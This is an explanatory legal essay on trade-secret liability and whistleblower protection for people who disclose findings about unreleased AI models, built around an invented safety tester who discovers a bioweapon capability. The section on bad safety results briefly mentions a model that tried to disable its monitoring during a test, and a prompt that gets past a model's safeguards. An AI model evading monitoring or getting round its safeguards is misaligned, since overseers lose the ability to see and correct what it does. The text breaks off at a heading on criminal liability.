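# Leaks and whistleblowing about unreleased AI: trade-secret liability and legal protection for disclosure

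## What separates a leak from whistleblowing?

Staff who test advanced AI systems before release learn what a new model can do, how it misbehaves and how well its safeguards hold, when few people outside the company may know the model exists. Occasionally, one of them discloses what they learned. If the company objects, it will probably call the disclosure a leak, while the person's supporters will call it whistleblowing.

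In everyday use the two words overlap. The academic article *Leaks, legislation and freedom of speech* says a leak can concern any subject, whereas whistleblowing usually concerns malpractice. The definition used by the anti-corruption group Transparency International is wider, covering "hazardous" activities as well as corrupt, illegal and fraudulent ones. A single disclosure can therefore be both, and the broadcaster VOA uses the term "whistleblower-leaker" for the person who makes it. People also choose the word to suit their view of the case. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, a congressman said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers, while OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

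Calling a disclosure a leak or whistleblowing does not decide a lawsuit. "Leak" is not a legal category. Freedom Forum's *Leaks and the Media*, a guide to leaks from government, says leaking is "sometimes" illegal, depending on the information and occasionally on the motive. "Whistleblower" is closer to a legal term, but each statute has its own list of people, subjects and recipients, so someone who qualifies under one may not qualify under another. A protected disclosure is one that a statute shields because of its content, its recipient and the discloser's belief. The outcome for any other disclosure depends on American trade-secret, contract and employment law, and a court can reach a different answer under each for the same email.

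### Three bodies of law

A dispute from outside the AI industry shows how one act can involve all three. According to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), Callington, an employee of the product-testing company UL, gave an unknown number of its confidential documents to *The New York Times*. UL dismissed him, then sued him for misappropriating trade secrets under federal and state law and for breaking the confidentiality terms in two agreements. It also sued for breach of fiduciary duty and conversion, which are older claims about loyalty and about taking other people's property. Callington replied that he had spoken on a matter of public interest and that the law protected him as a whistleblower.

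Trade-secret law covers information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft* describes misappropriation as acquiring such information by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent in breach of a duty. Disclosure can be misappropriation even if an employee acts out of conscience and gains nothing. Owners can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) or under similar laws in most states.

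A leak can also breach the employee's contract. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which often covers more than trade-secret law does. OpenAI's exit paperwork, which became public in 2024, is an extreme case. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes how departing employees had to accept broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even based on publicly known facts. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. But American law still lets adults sign away most rights, and courts refuse to enforce such a promise only when it violates an important public policy. Employees therefore cannot be sure in advance whether a court would enforce their NDA.

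Whether the person keeps the job depends on employment law. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, so the company may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes are exceptions to that rule, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the federal ones protect only particular groups of private-sector workers, such as railway and food workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill for the AI industry, dates from May 2025 and was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). State law adds some protection. California's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or inside the company, and courts in many states will not let an employer dismiss someone for a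 reason that violates a clearly established public policy.

These rules can give different results for the same disclosure. An employee who confirms already public information to a reporter does not misappropriate a trade secret, because the information is no longer secret, but may have broken an NDA and may well be fired.

### Immunity from suit and protection from retaliation

The law protects people who disclose information in two ways, which are often confused. Immunity from suit means that a disclosure cannot make the person liable under trade-secret law. Protection from retaliation means that an employer may not dismiss or punish someone for a disclosure, but it does not by itself bar a trade-secret suit.

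Under the DTSA's immunity provision, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret "in confidence" to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The immunity covers an employee who takes documents to a private lawyer on those terms, but it does not stop the employer from firing them. Protection from firing would have to come from another statute, and there may not be one that applies.

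Conversely, a disclosure can be protected from retaliation but may not qualify for federal immunity, which depends on a suspected violation of law. An Illinois statute that the Institute for Law & AI singles out protects any employee who discloses information in the good-faith belief that it concerns a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. The statute therefore covers an employee who reports a lawful but dangerous practice to a state official.

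Even a person who has the immunity may have to prove it in court. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, carried boxes of documents out of the office in 2016 and gave them to his lawyer, and Unum sued him under trade-secret law. The judge declined to dismiss the claim, because nothing in the record yet showed what Loftus had taken or whether he had any other use for it, and ordered him to hand over the documents and destroy his copies. The law professor Peter Menell objected to the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argues that Congress meant to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself, and that an immunity they must prove after months of litigation is only a defence. He seems right about the purpose, but the judge did have a practical difficulty, since an employer's complaint will rarely show why the employee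 took the documents.

The immunity also covers only trade-secret claims. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (Northern District of Ohio, 2021), a man who had shared company documents only with his lawyer and, through the lawyer, with government officials faced six claims. Besides trade secrets, the complaint alleged breach of contract and violation of the federal law on computer misuse. The law firm Correia & Puth reports that the judge later limited the contract claim to conduct that the federal whistleblower laws did not cover.

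Whistleblowers who are protected from retaliation can still face claims from their employers. Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, reported what he believed to be wrongdoing to federal regulators in 2015, lost his job and sued for retaliation. The bank countersued for breach of his confidentiality agreement, conversion, disloyalty and computer misuse, among other claims. It brought no trade-secret claim, though the judge thought some of the files he took probably qualified as trade secrets, so immunity under trade-secret law would not have ended the case.

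The legal protection for a disclosure can depend on who receives it, even when the employee, the grievances and most of the documents are the same. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), a judge in the Southern District of California considered a bank employee's disclosures one at a time. If Erhart's account was true, the bank could not enforce the confidentiality agreement against his reports to regulators. His right to copy files depended on whether he reasonably needed them to support his allegations. He had also emailed a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers to his mother for safekeeping, and his legal position there depended on whether he had good reason to fear that the bank would destroy evidence. None of the whistleblower laws he relied on protected a leak to a newspaper, although the bank had not shown that he made one.

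Erhart eventually won his case against the bank, but copying its documents also exposed him to a large personal judgment. In 2022 a jury found for him on all his claims and rejected the bank's six remaining counterclaims, according to his lawyers at the Gillam Law Firm in *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022). The Ninth Circuit upheld the award of $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), more than nine years after he filed suit. In the meantime the bank's chief executive had sued him separately in state court over personal and confidential information in the documents he copied and sent to regulators. Oncidi (2024), in *Garrabrants v. Erhart*, reports that the jury there awarded $1,502 and the judge added more than $1.3 million for the executive's legal fees. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2023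 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

### Why companies want secrecy and outsiders want disclosure

The commercial case for secrecy is that a developer has less reason to pay for research if a rival can get the results by hiring one well-placed employee. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours stronger whistleblower laws, concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about an advanced model would let companies take each other's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) by poaching staff. Confidentiality also has a use inside the company. The judge in Erhart's case cited an older decision to the effect that employers who cannot rely on it will limit what colleagues tell one another. In an AI company, that could mean fewer people see the test results, which could harm safety.

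The other worry is theft, which gives the public an interest in secrecy too. A criminal group or foreign state that stole a dangerous model would gain its abilities, and a detailed published account of those abilities might help others reproduce them. Companies apply this reasoning even to people they trust. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, but withheld the designs of its models because they might leak, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

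But insiders often learn of a danger first. People who had worked at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic argued this in the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn", and Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) took it up in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* when they called for new legislation. These writers are advocates, but their premise is close to true by definition for an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company can run it without permission. Insiders also have strong reasons to keep quiet. Ben Gantt, a law student writing for the blog OnLabor, cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised OpenAI publicly although it had at first made his equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on his not disparaging the company. Protecting such people is an inexpensive way for a government without inspectors inside these companies to learn of dangers.

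Another complaint is that companies claim trade secrecy for things it was never meant to cover. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) collected cases in which owners had used trade-secret arguments against journalists and whistleblowers, and called the trend alarming.

I think the two cases conflict less often than the rhetoric suggests, because they mostly concern different information. The argument from investment is strongest for weights, designs and training methods, which a competitor could use immediately. The argument from danger mostly concerns safety findings, meaning results about a model's dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour or safeguards. But a safety finding can also reveal a method that a competitor could use, and some of the hardest disputes will be about findings of this kind.

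### The tester in San Francisco

The rest of this discussion uses one invented case. A safety tester works in San Francisco for a company that develops advanced AI models, and has signed the company's NDA. During ordinary work, the tester finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a biological weapon.

In version A, the company has publicly said that its tests found no such capability. In version B, it has said nothing and has apparently broken no law. The danger is the same in both, but the legal protection may differ, because a false public statement may be illegal and many American protections cover reports of illegality but not reports of danger. The Institute for Law & AI used a very similar example to show this gap in California's general whistleblower statute. California has since enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes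 expert-level help with a biological weapon among the dangers it names.

The tester could tell a manager, which would keep the information inside the company. The worry is what happens to the tester if they keep raising a subject the manager would rather drop.

The tester could also go to the state attorney general, a government official who can investigate, but there seems to be nothing to investigate in version B.

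An outside evaluator such as METR is neither the employer nor the government. It is an independent body that tests a company's models or reviews its safety practice by agreement. It might understand the finding better than the employer or the government would, and it may already have seen half of the evidence with the company's permission.

A journalist can reach everybody at once, including the people who would like to build the weapon.

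Telling a rival company is usually the least defensible choice, since a rival has the most to gain commercially from the news. But a rival with a similar model may be the only other organisation able to check whether its own system does the same thing.

Whoever the recipient is, the tester must also decide what to disclose. The tester could say in one sentence that the model has the capability, share the test scores, or hand over a copied file of the prompts and answers that show how to bring the capability out.

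## Which facts about an unreleased AI system are trade secrets?

A company that sues over a leak must prove that the information was a trade secret. If it cannot, its trade-secret claim fails, but it may still have a claim under the employee's NDA. A court can find that some facts about a model are trade secrets and others are not, so the tester in San Francisco might be liable for the file attached to an email but not for the message itself.

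### The definition

The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all types and forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. In 2016 Congress replaced "the public" in this test with people who could obtain economic value from the information, so a training trick that every leading laboratory already uses is not a secret merely because the public does not know it.

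California's version, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also requires reasonable efforts to keep the information secret and independent economic value from its not being generally known. It omits the wording about whether others could readily find the information out. That difference might matter for a released model, whose behaviour any customer can test, but hardly for one that no outsider can run.

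Almost any fact about an AI model is the type of information that can be a trade secret, even if an employee carried it out only in memory. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model criminal jury instruction, treats memorised facts as potential trade secrets but excludes an employee's personal skills. Graves and Katyal point out that this exclusion can cover know-how that nobody outside the company has. A tester who has become good at designing tests for dangerous capabilities can therefore take that skill to another job, but probably not the company's own set of test questions.

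An AI company usually has little trouble showing that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. In *In Re Providian Credit Card Cases*, the Californian appeal judge Kay (2002) listed the usual evidence: restricted access, physical separation of the material, confidentiality agreements and warnings on documents. A company that makes its staff sign NDAs and limits who can open its test results already has most of this evidence.

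Most arguments about safety findings will be about the remaining requirement, value. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of the case law, a secret need only give its owner a more than trivial advantage over others who lack it. The owner can also prove value indirectly, for instance by showing how much it spent producing the information. Graves and Katyal object that spending money on something does not make it a trade secret, and Dickinson complains in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value* that such evidence has let courts gradually stop asking about competition. Hrdy warns in *The Value in Secrecy* (2022) that courts risk giving trade-secret status to merely confidential information if they do not examine value closely.

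Some courts do examine whether information has independent economic value from being secret. Sadrudin Laiwala, an engineer at a division of Hyundai Electronics America, allegedly copied a DVD copy-protection system before he left, and a California court convicted him of stealing a trade secret. The Court of Appeal reversed the conviction, according to Proskauer's *People v. Laiwala* (2004), because he had taken the system's "master key" and the prosecution had not shown that the key itself had such value. In the Providian case, a credit-card company wanted to keep its telemarketing scripts under seal, and one of its vice-presidents swore that they had cost a great deal to develop and that competitors could use them unfairly. Justice Kay found such statements too vague, and noted that the company had already been reading the scripts to members of the public over the telephone.

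### Weights, training methods and release plans

Model weights are the easiest case to classify as a trade secret. A competitor that copied them could run the model without paying to train it. Selling access to the model does not reveal the weights, since customers see only its outputs, but a company that publishes the weights for anyone to download gives up the secret.

Training methods usually qualify too, if the company can define them specifically. The American Law Institute puts the burden of defining the secret on its owner, and a court may demand more detail when the claimed secret is close to an employee's general skill. A particular mixture of training data would probably be definite enough, but "our approach to reinforcement learning" probably would not.

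A method can be a trade secret even if it failed, because knowing what failed has value. Lawyers call this negative know-how. If a laboratory spends four months discovering that a training technique makes its models unstable, a rival that hears about it saves that time. Some early decisions protected only secrets that the owner was using in its business, which left protection for failed experiments in doubt and could deny it during research and development. The American Law Institute rejects that requirement, as does the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model statute that most states have adopted. An unreleased model can therefore involve many trade secrets before it earns any revenue.

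Release plans used to be doubtful as trade secrets partly because the 1939 edition of the Restatement limited trade secrets to information in continuous use, which excluded one-off matters such as a secret bid or a forthcoming announcement. Modern definitions set no minimum lifetime. A launch date can qualify if a competitor could use it, perhaps by bringing forward its own launch, but it stops being a secret once the company announces it. A model's codename is harder to defend because it is hard to see how a competitor could use it.

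### Does a bad safety result have value to a rival?

A model's score on an ordinary benchmark, such as a standard programming test, can have value to competitors before the model is released. They can use it to judge how far behind they are and whether to hurry. The value is temporary, because companies tend to advertise good scores at launch.

A company would be harmed if people found out that its model gives expert help with a biological weapon, but that harm is not enough to make the finding a trade secret. The statute requires that the information be valuable because others do not have it. One way to check is to imagine that a rival learns the result and tells nobody. The secret has competitive value if the company would lose something even then, but if the harm would begin only when customers, regulators and newspapers found out, the company is protecting its reputation.

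A court-appointed special master drew much the same line in *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018), a sex-discrimination suit in which Microsoft argued that its workforce diversity figures were trade secrets. As Graves and Katyal recount, the special master distinguished strategies that a competitor could use from data that could only damage the company's reputation, and held that treating the data as confidential did not make it a trade secret. This ruling comes closest to covering a bad safety result, but it concerned what a court should keep secret during a lawsuit, not whether an employee was liable for a leak.

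The company could reply that the statute refers to people who can obtain economic value from the "disclosure or use" of the information, and a rival might win customers by publicising the result. But this argument would make almost every embarrassing fact about a business a trade secret, since someone can usually profit from publicising it. It also ignores the word "independent", which, according to a review of Hrdy's article published on the legal site Jotwell, means that the secrecy of the information must itself provide the competitive advantage.

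Negative know-how is a better argument for the company, though its strength depends on how much the finding reveals. A rival learns little from "The model helps with biological weapons," though it might check its own model or guess that the launch will slip. It learns much more from "The model still helps with biological weapons after we removed these papers from its training data," which shows that one expensive remedy does not work. Safety researchers may need the same information. Lyndon makes a similar point about pollution in *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation*. Knowledge about pollution can be commercially valuable while few people have it, and can help doctors identify a disease once they have it too.

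The one-sentence warning is therefore the least likely of the tester's three possible disclosures to be a trade secret, although the threshold for value is low enough that a court could disagree. Detailed scores are riskier to disclose, especially if they compare several versions of the model and so show which changes worked. The copied file of prompts and answers is the riskiest because it may contain the company's own testing methods, which a competitor could reuse.

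A single prompt that gets past the model's safeguards may be very dangerous to publish and still not be a trade secret. It is similar to a password, which Jotwell's reviewer gives as an example of something whose secrecy is important but confers no competitive advantage in itself. Laiwala's master key was similar.

The same distinction applies to incident records. A report that a model tried to disable its monitoring during a test is mostly embarrassing, while a log that shows how the monitoring works could help a competitor build its own. Companies have tried to protect even simple incident counts. Graves and Katyal describe two suits in which journalists sought workplace-injury figures that employers, including Amazon, had submitted to the federal government. The government refused on the employers' behalf, arguing that rivals could use the numbers to work out a firm's capacity, productivity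 and insurance costs. Federal judges in California ordered disclosure in 2020. One noted that the employers had explained why they opposed releasing the figures but not how they handled them.

Those cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records unless an exemption applies. The exemption for confidential business information is easier to satisfy than trade-secret law because, since 2019, companies have not had to show that disclosure would harm their competitive position. The employers still lost, but chiefly because federal rules already let workers obtain the injury records and pass them on. Staff at AI companies have no such general right to share incident logs.

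### Can evidence of wrongdoing be a trade secret?

The definition of a trade secret has no exception for information that reveals a crime or a broken promise. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, argue that the usual tests of secrecy, precautions and economic value cannot supply one, because they show only that a company wants to keep the information private, which it may want even more when the information is incriminating. For example, a music-streaming service's algorithm for picking songs might be an ordinary commercial product or might secretly discriminate against some artists. Outsiders cannot tell which without examining the algorithm, but letting enough of them examine it would destroy the secret. A judge could examine it in private, but the three professors doubt that courts and agencies will often have the resources to do this well.

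This problem is acute for AI test records because experts can disagree about whether a set of answers would help someone make a weapon. Evidence that a company broke its safety policy can be simpler. Suppose an email shows that managers skipped a biology test that the policy required. A rival could not use that fact in its own products, so the fact probably fails the value requirement. But if the email also attaches results from tests the company did run, those results may be a trade secret despite the managers' misconduct.

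Courts face a similar conflict in evidence law. Under California Evidence Code section 1060 (Public.Law), the owner of a trade secret may refuse to reveal it in court only if the refusal will not "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The rule covers what a party must produce in a lawsuit, so it does not excuse a leak, and its limit may be weaker than it appears. Buccafusco and colleagues cite a 2015 case in which a California appeal court applied the privilege to software that had linked a defendant's DNA to a crime scene, although he could have faced the death penalty. Kapczynski (2022) identifies several older, largely forgotten Supreme Court decisions that rejected trade-secret claims when they conflicted with the public's right to know.

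The most helpful authority for the tester is comment c to section 40 of the Restatement. According to it, people usually disclose trade secrets to make money from them, and liability for other disclosures is unclear. A former employee who publishes secrets in revenge for being dismissed is liable. But a court is likely to recognise a privilege, or legal excuse, for disclosing information that is "relevant to public health or safety", relevant to a crime or civil wrong, or relevant to another matter of substantial public concern. Whether the privilege applies depends on what kind of information it is, why the person disclosed it and how they obtained it.

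This would help in version B, where the company has apparently broken no law, because danger to the public is enough by itself. Unlike the DTSA's immunity, it is also not limited to disclosures to officials and lawyers. The tester came across the finding during ordinary work, which counts in their favour, though copying the prompt file without permission might not.

It would still be rash to rely on the comment. A Restatement does not bind courts, and the American Law Institute concedes in a later comment that there is little case law on such disclosures. The Restatement also predates the DTSA by two decades. The immunity Congress included in the DTSA in 2016 is much narrower, and a company would argue that Congress did not intend a wider excuse to survive alongside it.

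### How a secret stops being secret

Information can remain a trade secret even if a company shares it in confidence with employees, licensees or outside testers, or if another laboratory discovers it independently and keeps it secret. Protection ends when people who could profit from the information generally know it or can easily look it up. Kay, quoting the Supreme Court, noted that protection also ends when the owner discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The American Law Institute would still allow protection after a limited disclosure if the recipients in fact kept the information to themselves.

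In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a plaintiff without a lawyer alleged that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed while using its public AI tool and built them into its products. Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California permanently dismissed her claims in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim*. She had not taken reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret, because by developing them in the tool she had voluntarily shared them with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of what the tool produced, but the judge held that owning information is different from keeping it secret.

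The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning could also work against an AI company. According to Mondaq, one employee's use of a personal account on a public tool could undermine an employer's claim. If researchers at a laboratory routinely paste unreleased test results into a competitor's chatbot, a leaker's lawyer will want the chat logs as evidence that the laboratory did not protect the secrecy of those results. A leaker who uploads the employer's documents to a public chatbot for advice may also be making an unauthorised disclosure.

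A trade secret disclosed by accident can still be protected. Under the federal definition of misappropriation, someone who knows they received a trade secret by accident or mistake can be liable for disclosing it, unless they materially changed their position before they found out. California has the same clause (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). The American Law Institute makes an exception where the accident resulted from the owner's failure to take reasonable precautions. A reporter who finds a draft launch announcement on a company's unprotected public website therefore has a better defence than one who receives it in a misaddressed email.

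Rumours do not usually end protection either. A secret does not lose protection just because someone could in theory reconstruct it from scattered public hints, and a combination of facts can be secret even if each one is public. News reports that a company is testing a new model would not free an employee to disclose the model's scores.

Courts have disagreed about whether an employee who learned something in confidence may disclose it after it has become public by another route. Some have held the employee to the original duty of confidence. The American Law Institute thinks liability should end once the information is no longer secret, which fits the statutes better because they protect only information that is not generally known. But this view would not protect someone whose own leak made the information public, because it was still secret when they disclosed it.

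### What California makes developers publish

A developer can also lose secrecy because the law requires it to publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what results would count as dangerous, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so evidence that it ignored its safety policy may now also be evidence that it broke the law.

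Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but not giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate it. The company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on the tester's unreleased model, however dangerous the test result. If the company uses the model internally, it must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California's public-records law doesn't cover those summaries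 or reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must normally file within 15 days of discovery.

When the model is deployed and the report is published, the report's contents will lose trade-secret protection, but the underlying prompts and logs will not. Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

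The redaction rule does not determine whether a dangerous-capability result is a trade secret, because a developer can also redact material on grounds of public safety. It could withhold the prompts that produced weapon instructions, for example, even if they had no value to a competitor. The developer also makes the first decision about what to remove, without needing the state's approval. But an official who later doubts a trade-secret claim will have a written reason for the redaction and, for five years, the original to check it against.

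## What can a person who leaks be sued or prosecuted for?

A company that traces a leak to one of its staff will usually look first at trade-secret law, which offers the most powerful civil remedies and carries some criminal penalties. It can add claims under contract, computer-access and copyright law, none of which requires the leaked information to be a trade secret. Separately, export controls can make it illegal to give certain technology to a foreigner, even if the company does not object.

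### What the owner must prove

According to an analysis on Mondaq, a company suing under the DTSA must show that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that the misappropriation caused or threatened harm. The secret must relate to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce, so an unreleased model can qualify. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

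A person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Under the statute (reproduced by the UN agency WIPO), acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knows or has reason to know that it was obtained by "improper means". These include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one, but not reverse engineering or working out the secret independently. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is wrongful if the person learned it by improper means, or knew or had reason to know that it came with a duty to keep it confidential.

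The tester in San Francisco did not acquire the finding improperly, but the company will call copying the prompt file to a personal account a breach of the duty of secrecy. If the finding is a trade secret, emailing it to an outsider without the company's consent fits the definition of disclosure, because the tester's NDA created a duty of confidence. The company does not have to show that the recipient used it. California's statute, as published by Justia, defines misappropriation in almost identical words, so the company can add a state claim over the same email.

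In this respect a leaker is easier to sue than a rival, because the email proves the disclosure without expert testimony. According to another analysis on Mondaq, a company may be unable to prove that stolen code shaped a competitor's model, since even the developers of these models cannot fully trace how a given input produced a given ability. Courts have sometimes accepted indirect evidence. In a 2019 case, the self-driving-car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction partly because a new rival demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of WeRide's employees left. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed that ability independently in that time.

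### The lawsuits between AI companies

Xuechen Li, one of the first engineers at Elon Musk's xAI, left in August 2025 for a job at OpenAI. xAI sued him, alleging that he had copied trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and resigned three days later, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. In September, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order that barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its secrets. The order found xAI likely to succeed against Li, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, but this was a provisional view and not a finding that he stole anything. Li later refused to say whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself.

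xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Its case came down to a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly described how xAI had trained its Grok 4 model. Judge Lin dismissed the claim on 15 June 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, which means that xAI could not rewrite its complaint and try again. She held that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not by itself amount to encouraging theft.

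She also held that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. The first slide in Li's deck was labeled "confidential material", but xAI did not allege that he had shown it to anyone. Even if he had, OpenAI's engineers might have thought the label referred to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment confidential, or that the material was sensitive without being a trade secret. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which the defendant allegedly received a report marked with the owner's name and the words "Internal Only", and was told not to show it to others. Many internal AI test reports probably look more like that report than like Li's slides.

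Finally, Lin held that OpenAI would not have been liable even if it had known, because xAI alleged only that OpenAI had listened. She read "acquisition" in the DTSA to require some active effort to get the secret, which passive receipt does not involve. The point is not completely settled. xAI cited a Ninth Circuit decision about Idaho's trade-secret law that used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that included coming into possession of something, though Lin thought the decision left the question open. Her reasoning would not help the tester, who made the disclosure, but it would help an outside evaluator who opens an unexpected email from the tester, at least until the evaluator uses the contents or passes them on.

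Apple alleges much more active conduct in the lawsuit it filed on 10 July 2026 against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. According to a comparison of the two cases on Mondaq, Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop after leaving, exploited a login bug to reach Apple's shared folders and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to interviews. If Apple proves this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it only received information.

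Apple has since expanded its allegations. Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* that Apple asked on 30 November to update its complaint. Apple now alleges that Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer and obscured the confidentiality markings on documents. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says it has no need for Apple's secrets.

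OpenAI makes a similar accusation against Apple. On 14 October, it told the court that a former employee had left with confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) reports that the employee had returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI, and had allegedly sent more than 100 files to personal accounts and described the product to senior Apple executives. OpenAI filed the allegation as a formal counterclaim on 27 November. Apple says it found no evidence for the claim. The files contained images, engineering data and supplier information for a hardware device, so even this dispute over unreleased AI does not involve a model or its test results. Neither company has proved theft, and the court has set a trial for 19 July 2027.

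### What a court can order

An owner usually wants an injunction first. This is a court order to stop disclosing or using the secret, and often to return the files. Under the DTSA, a court cannot use an injunction to stop a person from taking a new job, and any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. The restraining order against Li restricted what he could do at OpenAI. In the Apple case, OpenAI agreed in October 2026 not to use the disputed information after the judge said he was likely to order it not to, Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*. Apple has since described this agreement as an order.

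In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also send federal officers to seize a laptop or drive without warning its holder. The trade secret's owner must show, among other things, that the holder would ignore an ordinary court order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. Anyone subjected to a wrongful seizure can sue for damages.

If the secret is already out, the owner will probably seek money. It can recover its actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment from the misappropriation not already counted in that loss. Alternatively, the court can award a reasonable royalty, roughly what someone would have paid for permission to use or disclose the secret. If the misappropriation was both wilful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award to punish the defendant, and may also order the defendant to pay the owner's legal fees.

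To take invented figures, suppose the tester gives the prompt file to a journalist, who publishes so much of it that the company can no longer use the prompts as a test and spends $600,000 writing a replacement. The tester earned nothing, so the ordinary award is $600,000. If the court finds wilful and malicious misappropriation, it may add up to $1.2 million, and $900,000 in legal fees would bring the maximum to $2.7 million. If the tester had instead sold the file to a rival for $200,000 and the company had lost the same $600,000, the ordinary award would be $800,000 and the maximum, with the same fees, would be $3.3 million.

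If a customer reads the article and cancels a $5 million contract, the company will call this part of its actual loss, which would raise the maximum before fees from $1.8 million to $16.8 million. The tester's lawyer would reply that the customer left because the model was dangerous, and would have left after reading a single sentence saying so. If that sentence was not a trade secret, misappropriation did not cause the loss of the contract. The lawyer's argument seems the better reading of the statute, which compensates loss "caused by the misappropriation", but if a court rejected it, the tester could owe up to $15 million more.

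The DTSA does not define "willfully and maliciously". The tester acted deliberately, so the dispute would be over malice, and evidence of a sincere safety motive should help the tester. An employer that failed to give an employee the required notice of the DTSA's immunity for certain confidential reports also cannot recover exemplary damages or fees from that employee under the Act. In the journalist example, this would reduce the award to $600,000.

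Defendants can recover fees as well, but only if the owner sued in bad faith. OpenAI sought $1,041,859.90 from xAI after the dismissal, saying it had asked xAI for evidence before the suit and received none. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the judge refused on 30 September 2026 because xAI's allegations, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious". An employee who, unlike OpenAI, could not afford to pay their own lawyers might have to settle a similarly weak claim.

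### When a leak is a crime

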